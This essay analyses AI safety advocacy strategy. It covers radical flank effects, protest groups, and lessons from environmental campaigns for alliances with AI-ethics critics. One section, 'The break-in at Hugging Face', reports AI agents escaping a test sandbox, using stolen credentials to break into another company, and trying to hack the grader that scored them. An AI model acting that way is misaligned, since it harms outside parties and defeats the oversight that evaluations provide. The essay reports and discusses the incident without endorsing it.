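Some AI safety groups see protesters as a liability, but research on radical flank effects is more favourable to protest than they might expect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. The researchers kept the description of a moderate group the same and varied whether the movement also had a radical group. Participants supported the moderate group more when the movement had a radical one. Radical tactics, such as property damage or violence, produced this effect, but radical aims did not. The moderates seemed less extreme by contrast, so participants identified with them more.

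The experiments show cause and effect, but they measured only what people said after reading short descriptions. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) studied a real campaign, in which the British group Just Stop Oil blocked parts of the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

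The rise was small, and the survey had no comparison group. The annual UN climate conference was under way at the same time and could have influenced the result. Simpson also worked on the second study, so the two are not fully independent. Both measured support for a moderate organisation rather than changes in the law.

PauseAI is in an awkward position between Encode and Stop AI. It is more radical than Encode, but it forbids its members to break the law, while members of Stop AI have blocked OpenAI's doors. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by someone said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Transformer reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence.

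On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years and written about the risk of human extinction from AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many social media users outside the AI world approved of the attack.

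The experiments suggest that an attack like this could make PauseAI look reasonable, but only if people see the attacker as separate from the group. Readers who learn that he used PauseAI's chat server may not see him that way. Encode is better protected from the association because it is best known for its work on child safety and transparency. The online approval is poor evidence that anyone benefited, since it was mostly about the attacker and rich executives.

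### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, made this argument before the attack in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when people see the two groups as clearly distinct. He thinks this is unlikely in AI safety, because few people outside the field know its factions and the same donors may fund both the protesters and the policy experts.

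Leicht also argues that a popular movement needs a simple demand that lasts, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, then the leading model, would soon have had an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down. He expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards whatever angers its members most, such as job losses or data centres. He fears that organised campaigning would also make existing public concern look manufactured. Politicians treat 5,000 angry callers as a sign of what millions think, but will discount them if a foundation paid for the phone bank. He prefers narrow organisations that speak for particular groups, and names Encode as a model.

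The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, that organised constituencies will decide what the law contains, and that it will omit AI safety groups' concerns if they stay out of politics. Transformer adds that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic, so an alliance with people who have other worries may be the only way to get extinction risk into a bill. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on the Just Stop Oil survey, thinks policy experts underestimate how well the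 public can follow a complicated subject.

The failure of Waxman-Markey gives some support to both sides. Theda Skocpol blamed the lack of organised support outside Washington, which is McCoy's point, but climate activists who tried to organise in coal states found it slow and unrewarding. Leicht fears that a movement will escape its founders' control, but this has had little chance to happen. The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco in March 2026 attracted a few hundred people at most. The protesters asked companies to pause if all the others did too, a more careful demand than Leicht expected from a crowd.

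### The break-in at Hugging Face

A crisis might settle such arguments by showing everyone the same danger. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models had reached the internet through an unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reports that they were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible. Amodei, citing METR's investigation, wrote that a swarm of agents had attacked targets they were not asked to attack and had tried to hack into the "grader" that scored them.

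Some people changed their position. Altman said the incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. Mowshowitz, who had considered it premature to force companies to slow down, now thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt until it fixed severe problems. The state legislators called the behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot" when they asked for a joint framework.

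The petition is weaker evidence of the incident's effect than its timing makes it seem. It came out only a week after the disclosure, and Anthropic had already called for a coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. The companies were moving in this direction before the break-in, which probably added signatures and urgency to a petition that was already being drafted.

The incident also did not produce agreement about a remedy. Amodei told every company to act as if it had happened to them, while Zuckerberg still insisted that each could look after its own models. Supporters of open-weight models saw the incident as an argument for their side, because Hugging Face had used such a model to analyse the attack. Soares, who already wanted a halt, used it to show that the petition's talk of "security measures" was inadequate. The incident brought people closer together on whether AI was dangerous,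 but mostly not on whom to trust with the danger.

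## How climate advocates chose their opponents

Climate campaigners agree that emissions are dangerous but have disagreed about whom to blame for them, and their choice of opponent largely determines who will help them. A campaign against coal companies can take money from gas companies, which sell a rival fuel, and can win votes from politicians in gas-producing states. A campaign against all fossil fuels loses that money and those votes but can keep the support of people who live next to gas wells. A campaign against economic growth can expect little help from unions, businesses or any party that promises higher incomes, even those that want less coal burned.

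### Growth and the utilities

David Brower blamed growth and made opposing it central to Friends of the Earth. In 1973 he asked Mother Earth News why Americans kept doubling their energy use instead of cutting it by 10% a year, a rate that would halve it in under seven years. He even worried about nuclear fusion, which might one day supply almost unlimited power, because people given a lot of energy tended to "go out and wreck something with it". Few companies could ally with someone who objected to plentiful energy from any source.

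The magazine credited Friends of the Earth with the main role in defeating the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971. But people could oppose one noisy, expensive aircraft without opposing growth. Opposition to growth in general achieved much less. The Sierra Club added a clause against unnecessary growth to its nuclear policy in 1974 and later dropped it.

Campaigners against particular reactors usually blamed the utility that wanted to build them, which shut out far fewer people. At Bodega Bay, libertarians, former members of a radical union and the owners of local creameries could all oppose PG&E. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* that local disputes make such partnerships easier, because the national parties often haven't told their supporters which side to take. A utility can also become a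 partner later, as PG&E did in the 2016 agreement to close Diablo Canyon. But a company beaten at one site can build at another, and PG&E built the Diablo Canyon reactors after losing at Bodega Bay.

### Did an oilman pay for Friends of the Earth?

Some supporters of nuclear power say that an oil executive funded the start of Friends of the Earth to damage a competitor. Adams (2013) wrote in *Robert O. Anderson* that Anderson, who ran the oil company Atlantic Richfield (ARCO), gave Brower $200,000 in 1970. Adams, a nuclear advocate, took this from a book by F. William Engdahl and cited no letter or financial record. Another pro-nuclear account, RPMA Networks' *Founded for oil money by a nuclear opponent*, gives the amount as $80,000 and the year as 1969. The organisation already existed by 1970, since the guide to its papers in the Online Archive of California dates its incorporation to 11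 July 1969, about two months later than the date in EBSCO's account.

An early gift from Anderson is plausible, because he supported other environmental organisations, but its size and date are uncertain. The alleged motive has much less support. His *New York Times* obituary, quoted in SourceWatch's *Robert O. Anderson*, says he favoured nuclear power, warned about global warming in the 1980s and more than once called for higher taxes on his own industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Arco founder led firm into major civic philanthropy* adds that he promoted mass transit, and does not mention Friends of the Earth. Adams answers that it is easy to praise nuclear power in public while working against it in private. Adams had also described Anderson threatening the Saudi king in 1956 with American nuclear technology that would make oil worthless, but later conceded, in Atomic Insights' *Smoking Gun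 Part 8*, that the envoy was most likely a different man, Robert B. Anderson.

In 1970 Friends of the Earth also joined a lawsuit to stop the trans-Alaska pipeline, which ARCO needed to bring its enormous Prudhoe Bay discovery to market. An oil company's proxy would be unlikely to do that. The timing of Brower's turn against nuclear power is less conclusive. He had been fighting the Diablo Canyon plant since 1966, but he told Mother Earth News that as late as 1969 he would have accepted a reactor elsewhere on the coast. His general opposition to nuclear power therefore began at about the time of the reported gift. He attributed it to nuclear waste and the risk of a cooling failure, and nothing in these accounts shows that Anderson's money changed his mind.

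### The Sierra Club and gas

The Sierra Club's dealings with the gas industry are much better documented, because its director disclosed them. The club started its Beyond Coal campaign in 2002 and made climate change its highest priority in 2005. Coal was an obvious opponent for a group with that priority. Burning gas for electricity emits 47% less greenhouse gas than burning coal, according to *Natural Gas Puts Greens in Tough Spot* (Sheppard, 2012). An earlier club policy, reprinted in Hart Energy's *Sierra Club Further Explains Its US Natural Gas Position*, called gas much cleaner than coal and generally accepted continued production from existing fields.

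Gas companies had a commercial reason to dislike coal. Luke Popovich of the National Mining Association, which represents coal companies, said gas companies needed a big new market and coal was blocking them from the biggest one, electricity. "What better hit man than the Sierra Club?" he asked in the Washington Free Beacon's *Clean Energy Gets Dirty*.

Between 2007 and 2010 the Sierra Club accepted more than $26 million from people and subsidiaries connected with Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's largest gas companies. Michael Brune, who became executive director in March 2010, gives that total in the club's *Clean Energy*. TIME's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry* reports that most of the money came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The club kept the gifts anonymous. In 2009 Carl Pope, Brune's predecessor, travelled with McClendon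 to promote gas over coal.

The Sierra Club's choice of opponent left some of its own members without help. Chesapeake and its rivals were extracting gas by hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which forces water and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Members in Pennsylvania and New York feared for their drinking water, and hearing that gas was better for the climate did not reassure them. In Sierra Club's *Fracking* (2012), members of the New York chapter recalled a "mantra" that the country needed gas as a bridge fuel, and wondered why the club was holding back.

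Brune came from the Rainforest Action Network, a group known for protest and civil disobedience. In August 2010 he recommended ending the gifts, and the board agreed. The club turned down another $30 million that he says the donors had promised verbally. That was about a quarter of its annual budget, and it had to cut staff. Chesapeake says the decision to end the funding was mutual.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that the gas industry bought the club's support. The club's board had accepted gas as a transition fuel around the time of the first gifts, and environmentalists such as Robert F. Kennedy Jr. were making the same case. In September 2010, after the club had refused the money, its board chairman, Robin Mann, still called gas "a flawed but necessary transition fuel". Brune says the gifts had no conditions, but they may still have made the leadership slower to listen to chapters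 that opposed fracking. Members could not judge this while the gifts were secret.

The club kept the secret for another year and a half. In the week of the disclosure, two West Virginia activists asked Brune whether the club had taken Chesapeake's money. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don’t Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012) reports that the club told members it was not taking the company's money. This was true, since the gifts had stopped in 2010, but very misleading. Brune made the gifts public on 2 February 2012, and many members of the New York chapter were relieved that the club had "come clean".

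That May the Sierra Club started a campaign called Beyond Natural Gas. The campaign had five staff members, while the club's coal campaign had 150, and local opponents of fracking still wanted more help. The board later adopted a policy against all fracking, which the club announced under the slogan that there are no "clean" fossil fuels. In a fact sheet, the club also said it would try to block every terminal for exporting liquefied gas.

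Pope and Brune disagreed in principle about taking industry money. Pope called himself "a big-tent guy" and argued that too few people agreed with the Sierra Club to save the world by themselves. Brune thought an advocacy group should never take money from an industry it was trying to change. Pope's argument is a good reason to work with gas companies against coal, but it doesn't justify hiding their donations. Brune's rule also cost less than it first appeared to, because Bloomberg Philanthropies openly committed $50 million over four years to Beyond Coal in 2011. Its founder, Michael Bloomberg, also supported gas if governments regulated it strictly.

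By September 2012, Beyond Coal had helped defeat 176 proposed power plants, by Sheppard's count. Falling gas prices had also made new coal plants less attractive, so the campaign cannot take full credit. Gas supplied much of the power instead, so the gas industry gained the market Popovich described even after the Sierra Club turned against gas.

### Other groups and fracking

EDF chose to push for stronger regulation of fracking rather than oppose all drilling. In August 2012 it announced a $6 million gift from Bloomberg's foundation to work on fracking rules in 14 states. Jim Marston of EDF said that opposing all drilling everywhere was "not a strategy, that's a bumper sticker". Food & Water Watch called EDF "sell-outs". EDF's Eric Pooley replied that companies were going to extract gas whether environmentalists liked it or not, so somebody had to fight for strong regulations.

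Even without taking gas money, NRDC came into conflict with local groups in New York. It told the state that the law required officials to consider alternatives to allowing drilling everywhere, such as protecting the land that supplies New York City's water. When the state's draft plan resembled those alternatives, local groups accused NRDC of designing "sacrifice zones". NRDC answered that it had made a narrow legal point and had not endorsed any of the alternatives. In December 2014 the state decided to ban fracking, citing uncertainty about its effects on health. The local groups that refused to discuss partial measures got more than the draft had offered, though it is hard to say how much they influenced the decision.

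### Divestment from all fossil fuels

In July 2012 Bill McKibben wrote in *Rolling Stone* that burning the fossil-fuel industry's known reserves would release about five times as much carbon dioxide as the world could emit and still have a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 2°C. By that reasoning, even a well-run oil or gas company was an opponent, because its value depended on selling reserves that had to stay in the ground. McKibben called the industry "Public Enemy Number One". Later that year his group, 350.org, began a national campaign to make universities, churches and pension funds sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies.

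The choice to campaign for fossil-fuel divestment gave students a target on their own campus, but it ruled out as allies the companies that had joined EDF and NRDC in the alliance behind Waxman-Markey. It also brought campaigners into conflict with university leaders who accepted climate science. Harvard's president refused to divest in 2013, arguing that the endowment was not a tool for political change. In 2021 the university said it would make no more direct investments in fossil-fuel exploration companies.

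By 2023 more than 1,600 institutions, with over $40 trillion in assets, had made some commitment to divest from fossil fuels. That total counts everything the institutions own. Their fossil-fuel shares were a small part of it, and some institutions promised to sell only their coal holdings.

The direct financial effect of divestment was probably small. When a university sells shares in an oil company, someone else buys them, and the company loses no cash. Divestment hurts the company only if so many investors refuse to buy that raising new money becomes more expensive. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury judged this unlikely for large oil and gas companies, but thought coal companies were more exposed because fewer people trade their shares. They expected stigma to do more damage, for example by making politicians more willing to pass restrictive laws.

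Some evidence suggests that the campaign changed the debate. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, the scholar who counted environmental groups' corporate ties, analysed American news coverage of climate change from 2011 to 2015. They found that divestment itself gained only limited support, but previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention and came to seem more legitimate. This is another case of a radical flank effect. The evidence is limited to news coverage, however, and voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016.

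### How the environment became a partisan issue

Some environmentalists also opposed individual politicians. From 1970 the group Environmental Action published a "Dirty Dozen" list of members of Congress with poor environmental records. The first list included Democrats, and one of them, the chairman of the House public works committee, lost his primary that year. With such lists, campaigners could punish a politician without turning the whole party against the campaigners. By the 2000s most large environmental groups reliably supported Democrats, so they had influence when Democrats governed but very little when Republicans did.

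In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Heninger (2024) argues that the movement could have avoided the mistake of becoming partisan. The paper starts with opinion polls. In the mid-to-late 1970s, Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say that the country spent too little on the environment. The gap closed during the 1980s, when Republican support grew faster, and opened again after 1990 as Republican support collapsed. When people were asked whether global warming would seriously threaten their own way of life, the gap grew from 15 points in 1997 to more than 50 in 2021.

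Heninger argues that neither environmentalism itself nor general hostility between the parties can explain why the environment is such a partisan issue in the United States. Of 17 wealthy countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2021, seven had no significant gap between left and right in people's willingness to change how they live for the climate. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other. France and South Korea had about as much overall partisan conflict as the United States, but almost none over the environment. A reader of Heninger's post objected that climate change, not the environment in general, was the partisan issue. Heninger replied that climate change was more divisive, but that other environmental issues had also become partisan since 1990.

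In Heninger's account, climate campaigners allied with Democrats, above all Al Gore, and failed to court rising Republicans who would have listened. Two failed policies then gave Republicans something to campaign against. The first was a tax on energy, measured in British thermal units (BTUs), that President Clinton proposed in 1993. Heninger calls it poorly designed because it taxed energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries. The House passed it without any Republican votes, the Senate dropped it, and Republicans won the House the following year after campaigning against it. Heninger thinks it was still not too late to court Republicans in 1995, when only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate science. The second was the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a treaty to limit emissions. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such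 treaty that set no limits for developing countries, and Clinton never submitted Kyoto for approval.

The votes don't fit his story neatly. Every Democrat who voted in 1997 opposed a treaty on those terms, and David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, was one of the senators who did most to stop the energy tax. In both defeats Democrats opposed their own president, and only later were the defeats treated as evidence of a division between the parties.

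### Objections to Heninger's account

Heninger makes a much stronger case for when the parties separated than for why. Critics have objected that his report reaches its conclusion mainly by ruling out other explanations, and that Gore and Clinton, rather than leaders of environmental organisations, made most of the choices it describes. They found little support for the claim that the organisations dealt with only one party. Heninger only briefly suggests alternatives, such as Gore sharing his 2006 documentary with a Republican like John McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger.

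The history of carbon markets supports both sides. EDF worked with the first President Bush on acid rain, which shows that a Republican White House was receptive around 1990. The Clean Air Coalition was angry at EDF for talking to the White House, which shows that some environmentalists did not want such allies, but EDF went ahead. McCain co-sponsored the 2003 bill for a carbon market, so environmentalists were still working with prominent Republicans a decade after the energy tax.

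The tie to Democrats also began before the 1990s. The conservative Heritage Foundation complained in *The Environmental Complex* (1977) that President Carter's administration had hired several NRDC lawyers, including one to run federal air pollution policy. Yet NRDC's board at the time included a Republican congressman, Paul McCloskey, as well as a Democratic one. Republican voters' support for environmental spending also rose sharply over the next decade, so the early alliance with Democrats was not enough to drive them away.

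A stronger rival explanation is that climate policy first threatened the profits of fossil-fuel companies in the 1990s, and that these companies were powerful enough to find a party to defend them whatever environmentalists did. Heninger agrees that the companies and conservative think tanks deserve more blame than environmentalists, but he concentrates on the movement because activists can control only their own choices. The disagreement is over whether better choices would have been enough. Britain is some evidence that they might have been, since it had BP and the North Sea oil fields but no significant gap between left and right in 2021. But Britain also had a Conservative prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who took up climate change in 1988, and campaigners cannot count on a conservative leader doing that.

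General polarisation probably explains part of why the gap later grew, since American parties moved apart on many issues after 1990. But it does not explain why the environment divided them more than almost any other issue. In a 2023 Pew survey about national priorities, the gap on protecting the environment was 47 points, about ten more than on any issue outside the environment and climate. Industry and Democratic leaders may have started the division, and general polarisation may then have made it worse.

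### What makes an AI bill partisan

Heninger compares AI safety to environmentalism in the 1960s or climate change in the 1980s, when most of the public had not yet taken sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) identifies four things that may lead politicians to take sides on AI: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area the bill seems to belong to.

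In a survey of 129 state legislators' offices in 44 states, conducted between December 2021 and early 2022, about 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal regulation. The partisan gap also depended on how AI was used. For police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but for self-driving vehicles the figures were 28% and 31%.

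Only about 2% of the 7,355 invited legislators took part, and none were from California or Texas. The sample included roughly 43 Democrats, so sampling error alone could move a percentage for Democrats by about 15 points. The large gap on policing is probably real, but small differences are weak evidence. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The researchers then traced debates over AI laws in three states:

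| Law | What it regulated | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019, amended 2021 | AI review of video job interviews | Both parties in 2019; some Republicans opposed the amendment |
| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers' use of AI | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition by police and schools | Democrats and some Republicans in favour |

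In Illinois, Republican support depended on the policy tool. Republicans accepted a rule requiring employers to tell applicants about the AI and get their consent, but some objected when the amendment required certain employers to report applicants' race. In Colorado, two bills drew different witnesses. The insurance bill set 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against 10 insurance associations and two chambers of commerce, a familiar contest in which each party knew its side. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition and only two witnesses opposed it, one from Clearview AI, a young company with little lobbying experience. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so legislators could also treat it as something other than a dispute about crime.

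Jacobson and colleagues call this last tactic "subsystem shopping", which means presenting a new issue as part of whichever policy area divides the parties least. They expect it to become harder as AI companies lobby more effectively and advocates ask for stronger rules. Some early agreement may also have been shallow, since Republicans could accept a disclosure rule to avoid tougher regulation while Democrats supported the same rule as a first step towards it. Because the researchers examined only bills that became law, they can't show how often partisanship stopped a bill from passing. None of the four laws concerned loss of control or mass harm, so the findings apply to AI safety groups only by analogy.

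The Idaho case most resembles the Sierra Club's alliance with gas. The American Bail Coalition, whose members sell bail insurance, was a leading supporter of the bill, and its director helped draft it. Its members would lose business if software led judges to release more people without bail. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, also helped win over sceptics by testifying about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. When opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, the sponsor offered to concentrate on transparency, and the legislature removed the requirement. The final law let the public inspect how the software worked but did not require anyone to show that it was fair.

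## Alliances between AI safety groups and AI-ethics critics

In Idaho, an alliance over bail software got a law passed, but the requirement for proof of fairness was dropped. AI safety groups risk a similar compromise whenever they join people with other aims. AI-ethics critics are plausible partners because they also want governments to restrain AI companies, but the two groups have been arguing in public since at least 2023, mostly about which dangers deserve attention.

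### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter asked whether humanity should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". As evidence that advanced AI posed profound risks, it cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others. The paper describes language models as systems that repeat patterns in text without understanding it, and warns about harms such as bias, not about machines escaping control.

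Bender, Gebru and Mitchell criticised the letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell added.

The letter's policy proposals were much less divisive. They included outside audits, liability for harm from AI, ways to identify synthetic content and institutions to cope with economic disruption. An AI-ethics critic could have supported most of these. The dispute was mainly about the reasons the letter gave and the people giving them.

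*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints each side makes about the other, partly to show that dividing them into two camps is too simple. AI-ethics critics say that AI safety researchers put probabilities on catastrophe without evidence and come from a narrow group, mostly highly educated white men. They also say that officials and funders listen to these researchers at the expense of people whom AI already harms. AI safety researchers say that the critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without a sound argument and use insults such as "spicy autocorrect" for large language models. Some worry that working only on present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

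The charge that critics underrate AI has become stronger since 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, which mere autocomplete could not do. But the break-in doesn't show how likely a far worse loss of control is, and more capable AI can also do more harm now, for example through surveillance.

Bristow and colleagues trace many of the arguments between AI safety researchers and AI-ethics researchers to different estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is, which new evidence could change. They also find a difference in values. AI safety researchers tend to focus on protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI-ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Two people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe could still disagree about whom to put first.

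### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this, arguing that a risk needs less evidence to deserve discussion when the possible harm is enormous. That argument supports talking about extinction, but it doesn't show that doing so has no side effects.

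In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda and colleagues assess each step of the distraction argument. One version holds that warnings about extinction increase excitement about AI and investment in it, which draws attention away from present harms. They doubt that the warnings increase excitement and investment, because the release of ChatGPT can explain all three. They also question whether more investment would necessarily distract anyone. They take more seriously the possibility that technology executives could distract the public by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves.

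*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether warnings about existential risk affect ordinary people's concerns. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

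As intended, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms also rose, by 0.18 points. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where they lowered ratings of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

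These results are strong evidence against the idea that one alarming article makes readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage. They also can't settle the version of the argument that matters most to AI-ethics critics, which is about institutions. Survey respondents can rate every danger highly, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, raises the same reservation about funding and regulators' attention.

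Money is the clearest case of a possible trade-off. Critics can reasonably say that Coefficient Giving's spending on risks from advanced AI could have funded research on present harms, but a foundation with different priorities might have spent it on something other than AI. The loss to AI-ethics research depends on how much of the money it would otherwise have received, which nobody has measured.

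Some people in AI safety fear that the ethics critics' issues will distract from their own. They believe that only drastic measures, such as an international halt, would help much, and that politicians will not consider such measures unless they understand that companies are trying to build something more capable than any human. They therefore see discussing biased hiring software with a senator as a waste of time.

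### How little the two fields work together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe four ways researchers can deal with the disagreement between AI ethics and AI safety, and estimate how common each is. They gathered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI-ethics conferences and half from AI safety researchers and laboratories. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, read the papers with full text available and scored each from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field's arguments, and separately on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

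| Mode | What researchers do | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other field | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Leave its arguments alone | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Include its concerns but avoid the disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Face the disagreements and look for joint work | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

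Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish a refusal from a difference in topic. A paper on making an image classifier more reliable may omit racial bias because it is about something else. The counts for the three rare modes are also approximate. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

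Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field, though this doesn't show who began the quarrel. The two fields meet mostly on questions of value. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, such as whose values an AI system should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers dealt with making models robust against attack. This is fairly encouraging for a political alliance, because campaigns are usually about values and rules, not engineering.

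*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields, so the link between them seems to depend on a few people.

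That concentration is less striking than it sounds, because the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the chains when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. This is mainly because some researchers have far more co-authors than others. A better sign of separation is that chains of five links or fewer connected only 16.9% of pairs across the two fields, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. But the separation is incomplete, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, by the study's keyword count.

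Methods may divide researchers as much as politics does. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics. Those with technical specialities collaborated less across disciplines and valued research on human subjects less. Most respondents were recruited through a conference that brings the two fields together, so others in these fields may be even less inclined to cooperate.

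Campaigners don't have to write papers together to be allies. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth ended up as allies without agreeing on tactics or sharing a board. But the separation between AI safety groups and AI-ethics critics probably means they have few mutual friends who can explain one side to the other when a joint campaign gets into trouble.

### Survival and justice in the campaign against nuclear power

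Opponents of nuclear power made two kinds of moral argument. Some appealed to survival, saying that a technology capable of catastrophe was unacceptable whatever its benefits. Others appealed to justice and democracy, asking who had chosen the risk, who would live beside the plant and who would mine the uranium. Amory Lovins, for example, objected to nuclear power's reliance on a remote technical elite, an objection that would apply even if a reactor never leaked.

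At Bodega Bay, people who resented being ignored and people who feared an accident could campaign together without deciding which reason was better, because both groups wanted PG&E to leave.

Climate change divided opponents of nuclear power who feared catastrophe from those who objected to distant experts making a town's decisions. People who oppose reactors as a threat to survival may change sides when another threat looks bigger. James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, declared in 2004 that nuclear power was the only green solution to global warming. Lower emissions don't address the objection to outside control. Absolute opposition based on fear of catastrophe has since become less common among environmentalists, while arguments about cost, fairness and local control have lasted better.

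An alliance over AI could split at the same point. People who fear extinction may accept highly concentrated power if they decide that one careful company, or a closed government project, offers the best chance of survival. They would then be defending what their former allies, the AI-ethics critics, oppose most. The critics could also leave first, if a company met many of their demands for justice by testing its models for bias, paying its data workers properly and submitting to public oversight. That company could still be building systems that nobody can control.

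Both kinds of opponent at Bodega Bay wanted to stop the same plant, which makes it a weaker precedent for this alliance. Many AI-ethics critics want to change how companies and governments use AI, and don't particularly want to stop anyone from training a larger model.

### The vote to protect state laws

In 2025, the broadest alliance on AI policy to date formed to defend states' right to regulate AI. Senator Ted Cruz had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into the Republican budget bill. Under the bill, states that kept enforcing their rules risked losing federal broadband money from a $42 billion programme.

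The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents, along with organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* adds faith leaders, child safety experts, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups. Neither mentions AI safety groups, which also opposed the moratorium but were probably a small part of this coalition.

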